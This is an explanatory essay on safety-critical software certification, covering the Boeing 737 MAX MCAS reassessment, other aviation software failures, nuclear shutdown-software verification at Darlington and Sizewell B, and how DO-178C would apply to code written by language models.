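| Time to get there, at 0.27 degrees a second | About 2 seconds | About 9 seconds |
| Movement in the 4 seconds that a pilot supposedly needs to respond | 0.6 degrees | About 1.1 degrees |
| Hazard class in normal flight | Major | Major |

The third row shows why the change mattered. With the original limit, MCAS would stop before a pilot was expected to respond, so even a slow pilot would face a stabiliser movement of only 0.6 degrees. With the new limit, MCAS would still be moving the stabiliser when the pilot was expected to step in, and a pilot who took nine seconds would face more than twice the movement that a four-second pilot would. The hazard's grade now depended much more on reaction time, as it did in the bounced-landing example.

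When a pilot countered MCAS with the electric trim switches, the function reset and could activate again five seconds later if the sensor still gave a high reading. If the pilot trimmed back less than MCAS had moved the stabiliser, the aircraft would end up further out of trim each time. The 2.5-degree limit applied only to each activation, so repeated activations could move the stabiliser further than that.

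### What Boeing reassessed

According to KNKT, Boeing's requirements document for the revised MCAS recorded that pilots in the simulator and engineers had re-evaluated the hazards, and that the classifications had not changed. An auditor looking for a link from the new requirement to a safety assessment would have found one.

Boeing mainly argued that high speed remained the critical case. It reasoned that the overall grade could stay the same because the limit at high speed had hardly changed and the pilots had already rated that case as more severe than the low-speed one. Boeing also decided that it did not need to simulate three seconds of unwanted movement at low speed, because the stabiliser would not reach its new limit in that time.

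KNKT gives two incompatible accounts of what Boeing simulated. One passage, which sets out Boeing's reasoning, describes a simulator evaluation in which MCAS went to its full limit at low speed and the hazard was rated minor. According to a later passage, Boeing simulated only the 0.6-degree limit, never the full 2.5 degrees. The difference matters for judging Boeing's diligence, but even the more favourable account leaves out repeated activation and the other alarms that a false reading would cause.

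Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single activation, because they assumed pilots would fully correct each movement before the next one. The reassessment relied on the same assumption about pilots as the original assessment, although the change had made that assumption far more important.

### The assumed pilot reaction

The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test flights, which allows one second for a pilot to recognise a failure and three more to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, looked for studies supporting these figures and found none (*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, 2019). The three-second figure dates from decades ago, when pilots watched the autopilot constantly. The panel points out that a test pilot who knows which failure is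 coming is in a very different position from an airline pilot on a routine flight. It cites a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

The flight recorder from Lion Air 610 shows how the assumption failed. When MCAS first acted, the captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, which fits the guidance, but he did not use the trim switches until MCAS had been moving the stabiliser for ten seconds. He then kept control through many activations by trimming back far enough each time. After he handed over to the first officer, who trimmed too little, the force needed on the column rose to 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75 pounds for a short two-handed pull.

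A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They took three minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, then switched off the electric trim and landed safely. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit had warned them that the aircraft was diving, an advantage that the assessment did not assume.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) adds that Boeing had evidence of slow reactions from the start. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and described the result as catastrophic. One session with one pilot could not establish how airline crews would perform on average, but it showed that even a highly skilled pilot could take longer than the assumed four seconds, and that the consequences could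 be much worse than "major".

### One sensor

The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air 610, it was using the left sensor, which engineers had replaced the day before the crash and which read about 21 degrees too high.

The "major" hazard classification allowed this design. KNKT explains that this class does not require a fault tree or a failure modes and effects analysis, two methods for working out how individual failures lead to accidents. Either analysis would probably have drawn attention to the sensor. A "hazardous" classification would have required a failure rate below one in ten million, which generally means comparing readings from two sensors.

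KNKT also reports that over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, Boeing recorded 25 stick-shaker activations on 737s during or shortly after take-off, mostly because of angle-of-attack failures. That is roughly one per ten million hours. The hazard was graded as major, which allows one per 100,000 hours, so the sensor looked about 100 times better than it needed to be. The same rate barely meets the limit for a hazardous failure and is about 100 times the limit for a catastrophic one, which the failure was in the two crashes.

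The panel also found a weakness in the arithmetic. Boeing's documents did classify an MCAS failure outside normal flight as hazardous. To reach a probability of one in ten million, the safety assessment multiplied the probability of the failure by the probability that the aircraft would be flying outside normal conditions, which it put at one in 1,000. This allowed MCAS itself to fail as often as once in 10,000 hours. The panel noted that this multiplication was not standard practice and that the one-in-1,000 figure came from guidance meant for choosing flight tests.

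### Who knew

The people at Boeing who revised MCAS and re-evaluated its hazards plainly knew about the new limit. In 2020 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General published a timeline of the certification. Courthouse News reports its finding that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the change. The FAA engineers responsible for certification and the staff who approved pilot training told the inspector general that they did not.

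The panel reached a similar conclusion, that the FAA "was not completely unaware of MCAS" but had received the information in fragments, through groups that were not in touch with each other. It found several reasons:

- Boeing did not update its certification plans, or some of the documents it submitted to the FAA, including the preliminary safety assessment, to describe the extension to low speed.
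- Many of the documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was spread over several of them.
- The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment. The assumptions behind it were in Boeing's internal papers.
- Even the summary arrived when the FAA was about to authorise certification flight tests, which was too late to influence the design.
- The FAA had first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, but later delegated it to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf.
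- Boeing removed MCAS from the draft of the crew's operating manual, so the FAA board that decided on pilot training did not fully understand it.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers for all of the company's aircraft programmes, while the Boeing organisation that did work delegated by the FAA had about 1,500 staff. The panel believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to safer design changes. It thought the FAA would have questioned using the stabiliser to change how the column felt, and would probably have noticed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the hinged surface that the column moves.

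The official accounts agree on most of these facts but disagree about blame. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that the inspector general faulted Boeing for not submitting documents about the modified MCAS. The House report, written by Democratic majority staff, is the harshest. House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) quotes the report's conclusion, which blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's senior Republicans, in a statement published by the trade journal AJOT, read the inspector general's timeline as showing that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions needed re-examining. In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation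 OIG agreed that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but found that the FAA had not properly understood MCAS. KNKT also criticises the airline's maintenance, its pilots' training and the previous crew's incomplete report of the fault.

These views conflict less than they seem to. The panel, too, found that the FAA had followed its rule for changed aircraft, and that the rule did not adequately cover cumulative effects or interactions between systems. If so, stricter enforcement of the existing rules would have helped with the missing documents, but not with the untested assumption about pilots, which came from the FAA's own guidance.

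The changes in the redesign closely match the problems the reassessment missed. The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues to resolve. Boeing says that in the new version, both sensors must agree before MCAS acts, it acts only once in response to a false reading, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

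On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. The software that failed was part of the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's position and movement. The developers had reused it almost unchanged from Ariane 4, although the new rocket flew a different path. An inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions reported the following month.

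One routine in the software converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold a value above 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number never grew that large so early in the flight. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed about five times faster, and the conversion failed about 37 seconds into the flight. The system reported a fault and shut down, as specified. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had failed the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

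The routine aligned the system before launch and had no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that the launch team could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need the routine to keep running.

Engineers should have reviewed a decision made for Ariane 4 when the software was reused on Ariane 5. They had identified seven conversions that could overflow but protected only four, partly to save processor time. They left the other three unprotected because they believed that physical limits or a large margin made an overflow impossible. This was true on Ariane 4 for the conversion that later failed, but nobody checked it against Ariane 5's trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory data out of the inertial system's requirements, so a test written from those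 requirements would not have revealed the problem. The project's full-scale tests also used a simulation of the inertial system instead of the real unit. Investigators later reproduced the failure by running the software with the actual trajectory.

The original engineers understood the assumption, and their partners had agreed to it. But the source code did not record the justification, and the board found that the amount of documentation had effectively hidden it from outside reviewers. A written link from each unprotected conversion to the speed range that made it safe would have given someone a reason to check again. With MCAS, by contrast, a reassessment was recorded, but it was weak.

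### Malaysia Airlines flight 124

On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur was climbing through about 38,000 feet when its nose suddenly pitched up. The aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet while its airspeed fell from 270 knots to 158, and the stall warning sounded. The crew regained control and returned to Perth, and nobody was hurt.

The cause was in a unit that measures the aircraft's motion and supplies the data to the autopilot and flight controls. The unit had spare accelerometers so it could keep working after one failed. One had failed in 2001, giving falsely high values, and the software had correctly ignored it for four years. When a second accelerometer failed during the flight, the software started using the one that had failed in 2001 again.

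The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the unit's original testing and certification had missed the anomaly, so this incident was mainly a failure of first-time verification, although people sometimes cite it as an example of a software update gone wrong. A later version can still matter in such a case if it removes code that happened to keep an old mistake from having any effect. An analysis of that change would have to find a dependency that nobody had designed. Trace links would be little help, because no requirement would mention that dependency.

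Testing the unit with only one failed accelerometer would not have revealed the mistake. A tester would have had to make one fail, let the unit record the failure, and then make another fail. A requirement such as "never use an accelerometer that has failed" covers that sequence, but a tester still has to think of testing it.

### The Airbus A320 recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from the pilots. The crew diverted to Tampa, where several people went to hospital. Airbus's analysis pointed to the elevator-aileron computer, which turns the pilots' commands into movements of the control surfaces. In late November, Airbus said that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and asked airlines to act on about 6,000 aircraft. EASA made the action compulsory with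 an emergency directive.

A high-energy particle can flip a single bit in a computer's memory, corrupting a stored value without damaging the hardware. Aircraft computers have to tolerate this, for example by checking stored values for errors or comparing the results of two processors. On most of the affected aircraft, airlines could fix the problem in a few hours by restoring the previous software version. Some older aircraft needed new hardware.

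That remedy suggests that the change had weakened some protection, leaving the new version more vulnerable than the previous one. If so, the change should have reopened the analysis of how the computer handles corrupted data, even if it was made for reasons unrelated to radiation. Airbus may still have done that analysis but missed a rare combination of events, or relied on a reasonable estimate of how often bits flip. The recall announcements did not explain how Airbus had assessed the change or who had reviewed it. EASA's directive described the computer's malfunction only as a possible contributing factor in the JetBlue incident, so it would be premature to group this case with the 737 MAX.

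### DO-178's safety record

Some crashes have involved software that met unsafe requirements, such as MCAS and the spoiler logic on Lufthansa flight 2904. Defenders of the current system leave out these crashes when they claim, as they often do, that software failing to meet its DO-178 requirements has never caused a fatal crash.

Lion Air 610 is an awkward case for the claim, even on the claim's own terms. Boeing's certified design included an "AOA DISAGREE" message to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. Another company wrote the display software for Boeing, and the installed version showed the message only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge. Lion Air had not bought the gauge, so its pilots never saw the message, although the sensor readings differed by 21 degrees.

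According to KNKT, neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed the missing function before the aircraft entered service. Boeing discovered the omission soon afterwards, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled a correction for the next display software update. KNKT found that the missing message contributed to the maintenance engineer's failure to correct the sensor fault after the previous day's flight. If the message had appeared, the crew of that flight would most likely have reported it, and the repair procedure for it includes checking the sensor values.

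This does not quite refute the claim, because the missing message did not push the nose down, and a defender can reasonably say that it contributed to the crash without causing it. Also, if the supplier's own requirements linked the message to the gauge, then the code met its requirements, and the failure happened one level up, where somebody should have compared those requirements with the system description. However, Boeing said in 2019 that the display software had not met the requirements for the alert. By that account, software that failed to meet its requirements contributed to a fatal crash, and the number of deaths attributable to such software depends on how strictly one reads "caused".

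The claim also leaves out incidents in which nobody died. On Malaysia Airlines 124, the software behaved in a way its designers clearly had not intended, but the aircraft was high enough for the crew to recover. A similar upset close to the ground might have been fatal.

Finally, suppose a piece of software had run for the 240 million flight hours in KNKT's figures without a dangerous failure. We could be 95% confident only that its dangerous failure rate was below about one in 80 million hours, which is some 12 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. Those hours would also count in full only for the version of the software that had flown them. The 737 had been flying for half a century when the MAX entered service in 2017, but no airline had any experience with MCAS.

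## How nuclear regulators check protection software

A reactor's shutdown software may go years without being needed, so operating experience reveals even less about it than about an airliner's software. But its reliability target, which concerns how often the system would fail when the plant needs it, is much easier to test. At Darlington, a Canadian power station, each shutdown system had to be unavailable for less than a thousandth of the time. About 3,000 realistic simulated emergencies without a failure would give 95% confidence that the software fails less than once per thousand demands, and a test rig can run that many in a few weeks.

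Nuclear regulators have also pushed further than aviation regulators into the finished code, most famously at Darlington and at Sizewell B in Britain.

### Safety categories and the IEC standards

Many countries outside the United States use standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). One of these standards, IEC 61226, sorts a plant's functions by their role in safety. Category A functions, such as shutting down the reactor, have a principal role in reaching or keeping a safe state. Category B functions support them, and category C functions help indirectly, for example by warning operators of a fire. If one computer performs functions from several categories, its software must meet the requirements for the highest of them.

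IEC's *Nuclear power plants* (2006), or IEC 60880, covers software for category A. IEC's *Nuclear power plants* (2018), or IEC 62138, covers categories B and C. The 2018 edition replaced one from 2004 and introduced traceability requirements, which aircraft developers had worked under since the 1990s. IEC 60880 has a stability date of 2024, after which the responsible committee can reconfirm, amend, replace or withdraw it (IEC, 2006).

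IEC 60880 requires verification of each phase, so verifiers compare the design with the requirements, and then the code with the design. The verifiers must have different managers from the developers. DO-178C's independence requirement is looser, since a colleague on the same project can do the verification.

Both IEC standards cover development tools, but neither has an equivalent of DO-330's five qualification levels. How much evidence a tool needs depends on the damage its errors could do and whether a later check would catch them.

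Simplicity counts for more in nuclear protection software than in aviation software. The IEC defines complexity as the degree to which a design, implementation or behaviour is difficult to understand and verify, so a program's length does not determine its complexity. Designers usually keep protection software simple by giving it very little to do. Lawford and Wassyng explain that at Darlington a separate computer runs the reactor from day to day, and the shutdown computers only decide whether to stop it.

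Redundant computers guard against broken hardware, but if they all run the same program, they share its mistakes, as the two inertial units on Ariane 5 did. IEC 60880 therefore has a chapter on common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several channels at once. A common defence is to add a second system that is built differently.

### The American route

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on standards from the IEEE, an engineering society. Its regulations incorporate IEEE 603, which covers safety systems in general, and its regulatory guides state which editions of more detailed standards it accepts. Regulatory Guide 1.152, revised in 2023, endorses the 2016 edition of IEEE 7-4.3.2, which covers digital equipment in safety systems, and Regulatory Guide 1.168 endorses IEEE 1012, which covers verification and validation. As with the FAA's circular on DO-178C, applicants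 may propose another method if they can justify it.

IEEE 1012 has four integrity levels, and the NRC expects safety-system software to meet the highest or its equivalent. At that level, the verifiers must be independent of the developers in three ways. They form their own understanding of the problem, they answer to a different organisation, and they have a budget that the developers can't cut. DO-178C has no counterpart to the budget requirement.

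### Coverage compared with DO-178C

On structural coverage, the nuclear standards are less prescriptive than DO-178C.

| Standard | Coverage of the code |
|---|---|
| DO-178C | Statements at Level C, decisions as well at Level B, MC/DC as well at Level A |
| IEC 60880 | No single fixed measure; an annex describes several |
| IEEE 1008, endorsed by the NRC for unit testing | Every instruction that can run, unless someone approves an exception |

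The annex to IEC 60880 describes measures that range from running every statement to exercising every term in a decision, and it suggests running each loop a minimum, a maximum and an intermediate number of times. IEC labels the annex "informative", meaning that it contains guidance but no requirements, so a developer could satisfy the nuclear standards with tests that fall short of Level A.

At both Darlington and Sizewell B, the reviewers also analysed the code without running it, so nuclear software does not necessarily get less scrutiny.

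### Darlington

The Darlington station, east of Toronto, has four reactors, each with two shutdown systems. One drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a solution of gadolinium nitrate, which also absorbs neutrons. Different teams built the two systems, using different hardware and programming languages. These systems were the first in Canada to make the shutdown decision entirely in software.

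Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993) interviewed most of the main participants for *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*. In 1982 the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, told the utility, Ontario Hydro, that it had no objection in principle to using computers for reactor shutdown. A 1985 audit found that the developers were not always following their own plan, and the board worried that they had begun coding before the specification was issued. By 1987, the board's staff could not tell from the documents whether the software implemented its requirements.

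The board hired David Parnas, a computer scientist, who recommended restructuring the code. Ontario Hydro refused. It argued that the software copied the logic of a proven hardware system and had tested well, and that a rewrite might introduce new faults. Late in 1988, its internal review concluded that the software compared poorly with the first edition of IEC 60880, but by then major changes would have seriously delayed the station. In January 1989, Parnas proposed leaving the code largely alone and inspecting it mathematically.

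The inspection had to show that the code did what the specification required and nothing else. These are the two directions of a trace, but the method was much stricter than linking requirements to code. According to *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011), some engineers rewrote the requirements as tables, a second team derived tables from the code, and a third team, independent of the second, compared the two sets.

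Suppose the specification gives this table for a high-pressure trip, with a gap between "on" and "off" so that the signal doesn't flicker.

| Pressure | Trip signal |
|---|---|
| 100 or more | On |
| Between 98 and 100 | Same as in the last cycle |
| 98 or less | Off |

The code may compute the trip signal through half a dozen intermediate variables. An analyst replaces each variable with the expression that produced it, until the signal depends only on the pressure and the previous signal. If the first row of the resulting table has "more than 100" where the requirements table has "100 or more", the two tables disagree at exactly 100. Ontario Hydro's safety staff decided whether such differences mattered, and the developers changed the code only if they did. A trace link would not have revealed the difference, because it records only that the routine and the requirement are related.

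Parnas, Asmis and Madey argue in *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants* that software can be acceptable in many safety-critical applications because of this systematic comparison of program behaviour with engineering specifications.

### What the inspection cost and found

The two systems had about 7,000 lines of FORTRAN, 13,000 of Pascal and 6,000 of assembler, although counts vary depending on what they include. When Craigen and colleagues asked again about the first system, they learned that it had only 2,547 executable lines and that most of the rest were comments. The specifications, code and proofs still filled 25 three-inch binders for each system, because the teams did almost everything by hand, using Microsoft Excel for the tables. Kelly's *Parnas Tables*, an account from inside the verification team, reports that one routine with 34 executable lines needed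 about 21 pages.

The two accounts differ widely on cost.

| | Craigen and colleagues | Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 35 person-years, with up to 25–30 people at one point | A rough sum that seems to assume 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year |
| Cost of verification | About C$4 million, a quarter of the cost of the computer systems | More than $18 million |
| Interest for each month of delay | C$20 million | About $54 million |

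Much of the gap comes from the hours, since Kelly's total is more than 90 ordinary person-years. By either estimate, delay was the larger expense. Craigen and colleagues estimated that it lasted at least two or three months and perhaps as long as a year, which at their rate would have cost between C$40 million and C$240 million. Parnas pointed out that the station also had mechanical problems, including vibration, so the software may not have caused all of the delay.

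The participants also disagreed about what the inspection achieved. Parnas said it found a major error that earlier tests and reviews had missed, caused by an ambiguity in the documents. Ontario Hydro and AECL, which developed the systems, maintained that nobody had found a safety problem. Craigen and colleagues report safety-related discrepancies in an earlier version of the software and none known in the final one. Nancy Leveson, working for Ontario Hydro, separately used fault trees to look for ways the code could cause a hazard. She found none, but her analysis led the developers to make 42 changes.

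Kelly concluded that the money bought no increase in safety. That is hard to reconcile with Parnas's error, but his criticism that the process neglected things such as the compiler, the operating kernel and timing is stronger. One of his managers, Rick Hohendorf, was frustrated by some of the rules but valued the work because deriving the tables forced people outside the development group to examine the code closely, which in his experience they never otherwise did.

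### The redesign

The board allowed full-power operation in February 1990. In its letter, it called the software "acceptable for the present" but "unsuitable in the longer term", and told Ontario Hydro to agree on a standard and then redesign the software. According to Wassyng and colleagues, the initial licence allowed no changes to the shutdown systems. The regulator feared that judging even one change might mean repeating the whole inspection, so the usual change impact analysis was of no use.

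For the new version, the engineers listed the changes they thought likely and confined each to a single module. They specified constants as ranges, so that a later change within the range would need no new proof. They also wrote a mathematical design document between the requirements and the code, which split one enormous comparison into two smaller ones. Lawford and Wassyng argue that critics are wrong to blame tabular methods for Darlington's cost, because any formal method would have been hard to apply to software written without verification in mind. Both men helped develop the later approach and Wassyng worked on the original inspection, so they have a stake in this argument, but it fits what happened.

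After the developers had finished redesigning the software, the regulator chose one slice of it, from requirements to code, and walked through only that slice with them. Since the developers couldn't predict the choice, they had to prepare every part as if it would be examined. This kind of audit depends on the rest of the program resembling the sample, which is a reasonable assumption when the same people followed the same procedures throughout.

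### Sizewell B and independent confidence

Britain faced the same problem with a larger program. The primary protection system at Sizewell B, supplied by Westinghouse, ran software usually estimated at around 100,000 lines. It had four channels and acted when two agreed. A secondary protection system, which did not use computers, backed up the primary one. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records a minister telling Parliament in 1991 that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the software's operation until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case.

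Nuclear Electric had outside analysts examine the finished code with MALPAS, a set of tools that originated at a British defence research establishment. An analyst first translates the program into the tools' language. The tools look for structural faults, such as code that can't be reached or variables that are read before they have a value, and work out how each output depends on the inputs along every path. They then compare that result with a mathematical specification of what should be true before and after each routine runs. This last step resembles the table comparison at Darlington, except that software does much of the algebra. People still had to write the specifications and interpret every mismatch.

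*The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) cites separate work by Nuclear Electric on showing that the program in the memory chips matched the source code. That closes one of the gaps Kelly complained of, because a compiler fault would appear as a difference between the two.

Nuclear Electric also ran statistical tests, feeding the system randomly varied simulations of plant faults. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and the simulated faults have to resemble real ones. Software that stores earlier inputs is harder to test this way, because its response may depend on months of earlier operation. At Darlington, engineers debated restarting the shutdown computers periodically so that each test could begin from a known state. Someone also has to read the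 results. Darlington's staff processed them by hand and were months behind, and when Parnas visited and asked to see the results of one test, he found a discrepancy.

British regulators have since made both demands routine. The developer must show production excellence, which means following good practice and complying with standards such as IEC 60880. The operator must supply independent confidence-building measures, which are tests and analyses of the finished product by people independent of the supplier. MathWorks' *EDF Assesses Nuclear Plant Software Safety with Formal Methods Using Polyspace* says that these measures must include static analysis (examining code without running it) for class 1 systems, which are meant for category A functions.

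The reasoning is that the two kinds of evidence fail for different reasons. A program can be wrong despite excellent records if everyone shared the same misunderstanding, and an analysis of the code can miss a whole class of error that a good process would have prevented. DO-178C includes tests of the finished program, but it doesn't require a new analysis by an outside team.

The protection software for Hinkley Point C, now under construction, will go through the same kind of analysis. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* calls it the largest formal proof yet attempted with MALPAS, and Power Technology reports that the assessment must come before fuel loading. Stroud reports that an EDF team using different tools on another project claimed 0.07 defects per 1,000 lines of code. That figure can include only the kinds of defect the analysis can find;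 proving that a program never divides by zero, for example, does not show that it trips the reactor at the right pressure.

### AI in safety functions

In September 2024, the Canadian, British and American regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They advise developers to consider an AI system's autonomy together with the consequences of its failure, and to apply established safety engineering to the system around it. The document offers principles and creates no new requirements. The IEC published a technical report on AI in nuclear plants, TR 63468, in 2023, but technical reports in its nuclear series are not normative either.

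A developer who wanted a neural network to decide when to shut down a reactor would still face the existing demands, and would find some much harder to meet than others. Statistical testing treats the software as a black box, so it could in principle be applied to a frozen network, and a test rig could run enough tests to check the network against the nuclear target. The Darlington method would not work. An analyst could replace every intermediate value in the network with the expression that produced it, but the resulting formula would have thousands or millions of terms, and nobody could compare it with a table of pressures. Even a modest network is therefore complex by the IEC's definition.

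### Licensing documents drafted by AI

A more immediate dispute is over using AI to draft licence applications. In 2025 Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced a project that does this for the engineering and safety reports. The developers argue that much of this work is compilation. NuScale's application to certify its small reactor ran to about 12,000 pages, many of which had to repeat existing information in the required format. The developers say the AI assembles the text, while engineers still do the safety analysis and check the draft.

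The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, criticises the idea in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025). It argues that licensing is a process of reasoning about safety, which the documents only record, and that a language model can introduce subtle errors that a reviewer could miss. It also objects to political pressure for faster licensing. In May 2025, a presidential order told the NRC to set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors.

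Richard Taylor, who checked the Darlington proofs for the regulator, found the formal specification laborious to write because it forced people to make decisions that the English version had left open. If a model had filled those gaps with plausible text, the documents would have been finished sooner, but the decisions might never have been made. This supports AI Now's objection in cases where engineers discover what they don't know by writing the document. The objection is weaker when a model copies a pump's rated flow from one approved report into another, provided somebody checks the number.

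Taylor also noted that the Canadian board had far fewer staff than the companies it regulated, so it normally audited their processes instead of reading everything. A tool that helps applicants write faster gives them less reason to keep their submissions short, and does not by itself help the regulator get through the extra pages.

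## Putting AI-generated code through certification

A language model can also write the software itself, and DO-178C does not forbid that. The standard's objectives concern the evidence for the software, regardless of who or what wrote the code, so a model's program has to pass the same reviews and tests as a programmer's.

Zrelli and colleagues ran the automatically generated code in their drone software through static analysis, measured its coverage against the Level B objectives and used ESBMC to search for violations of safety properties. None of these steps depended on where the code came from. In September 2026, EASA (2026) similarly told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that an AI tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output.

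So the case for certifying AI-generated code is sound, provided the verification is full and independent. The table shows how DO-178C applies to each task a developer might give to a model.

| Task given to the model | DO-178C's position | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Any task | Silent on AI, but the plans must describe the development tools | Name the model and say how people will check its output |
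| Draft requirements | Allowed | Review them, and send derived ones to the safety engineers with reasons |
| Write source code | Allowed | Review it against the low-level requirements, the design and the coding standard |
| Propose trace links | Allowed | Check that each link is true |
| Write tests | Allowed if the tests come from the requirements | Review the tests and explain every coverage gap |
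| Write both the code and its tests | Silent | Decide whether the tests are still an independent check |
| Write requirements for finished code | Allowed for existing software with missing records | Compare the new requirements with the system requirements |
| Review in place of a person | Forbidden unless the developer qualifies the model as a tool | Qualify it, or do the review |

### Following the coding standard

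At Levels A to C, code has to follow a coding standard the developer chose in advance. A common choice is MISRA C++, a list of more than 200 rules against risky constructions, such as implicitly converting a signed number to an unsigned one. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked five chatbots for the same short program, a set of checksum routines for detecting corrupted data. The request required full compliance with MISRA C++, but none of the five programs fully complied.

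| Chatbot | Lines of code | MISRA violations | Compiled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 | 13 | No, 2 errors |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 69 | 18 | Yes |
| Copilot | 68 | 25 | Yes, 2 warnings |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65 | 32 | Yes |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | Yes, 3 warnings |

All five are out of date, and one program from each would be too few to rank them. The totals also exaggerate the problem, because 12 of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of sample data. Umer attributes only one to the checksum routines themselves, and ChatGPT corrected that one when asked. An ordinary analysis tool listed all these violations automatically, and a certification project would run such a tool no matter who wrote the code.

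A good score on such a check proves less than it seems to. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which Amazon Web Services and the automotive supplier AUMOVIO set aside 822 functions of production code and had language models write them again from the documentation and linked requirements. Simple pattern checkers then counted how often each version broke coding rules that AUMOVIO's engineers had prioritised.

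| Author of the code | Violations per C function | Violations per C++ function |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 1.22 | 1.73 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on AUMOVIO's code | 1.31 | 1.81 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the same code without near-duplicates | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| Amazon Nova Pro, prompted | 1.63 | 2.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 1.80 | 2.61 |
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 0.84 |

The study appeared in October 2026, but its models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score differently. Its explanation of why the engineers did worst in C is more lasting. The models' functions checked every input for missing data, while the engineers often left this check out because they knew another part of the program guaranteed the data would be there. The pattern checkers analyzed only one function at a time, so functions that repeated the check scored higher. Zinovyeva and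 colleagues conclude that the score reflects the checkers' criteria rather than better code. They didn't compile the functions, test them or check them against their requirements.

Those extra checks would also cause trouble in an aircraft project. Suppose a model added a line to the spoiler function to command "retract" whenever the block of sensor data is missing. If the calling program always supplies the block, no test written from the requirements will run that line, leaving a coverage gap that the developer has to resolve.

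### Choices that nobody recorded

Even a detailed requirement leaves something open, and whoever writes the code fills it in. LLR-2 in the spoiler example refers to the wheel speed on each main leg. If each leg has two wheels, with a sensor on each, a model might produce this:

```c
left_speed  = max(left_inner, left_outer);
right_speed = max(right_inner, right_outer);
if (now - last_update > 200) { left_speed = 0; right_speed = 0; }
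```

The last line is a timeout that treats the wheels as stopped if no reading has arrived for 200 milliseconds. That's reasonable in flight, where an old reading might otherwise raise the spoilers. After a light touchdown, though, a short interruption in the data would keep the spoilers down. The 200-millisecond limit isn't in any requirement, so it should go to the safety engineers as a derived requirement. The developer has a fair chance of noticing it, because tests that never interrupt the data will leave the two assignments uncovered.

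The first two lines are harder to catch because they run in every test, and a link from them to LLR-2 looks right. But they contain a safety decision, made by calling `max` to take the faster wheel. With this choice, one sensor stuck at a high reading makes the whole leg count as spinning. Taking the slower wheel instead could let one dead sensor keep the spoilers from extending.

Human programmers also make choices they don't record, such as the one about the flaps in line 7 of the original function. AUMOVIO's data seems to contain some of these. Zinovyeva and colleagues print an abbreviated training example in which the check on engine speed cites its requirement, but the check for missing data beside it is labeled only "null guard". A model trained on such examples would probably learn to add guards without citing a requirement.

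The reason for a choice is harder to recover later when a model wrote the code. A reviewer can ask a programmer why the timeout is 200 milliseconds, and "I copied it from the last project" is a useful answer. A model will also give a reason if asked, but it composes that reason afterwards, and the reason may have nothing to do with how it produced the number. Developers can tell the model to list everything the requirement left open before it writes any code. This should help, but as with automated link recovery, nobody can see what is missing from the list.

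### Requirements written to fit the code

DO-178C lets developers reconstruct missing records for software that already exists, and language models make this much less work. In the talk *AI-based Tooling*, Charrier (2026), an engineer at the software company Wind River, says AI is useful, for example, for working out what existing code is meant to do in order to write its requirements.

The difficulty is the word "intended". A model that reads line 7 can easily write a requirement to retract the spoilers whenever the flaps are up. That requirement fills the orphan's empty cell but doesn't show that the behaviour is safe. Somebody still has to compare the new requirement with SYS-1, which makes no exception for flap position.

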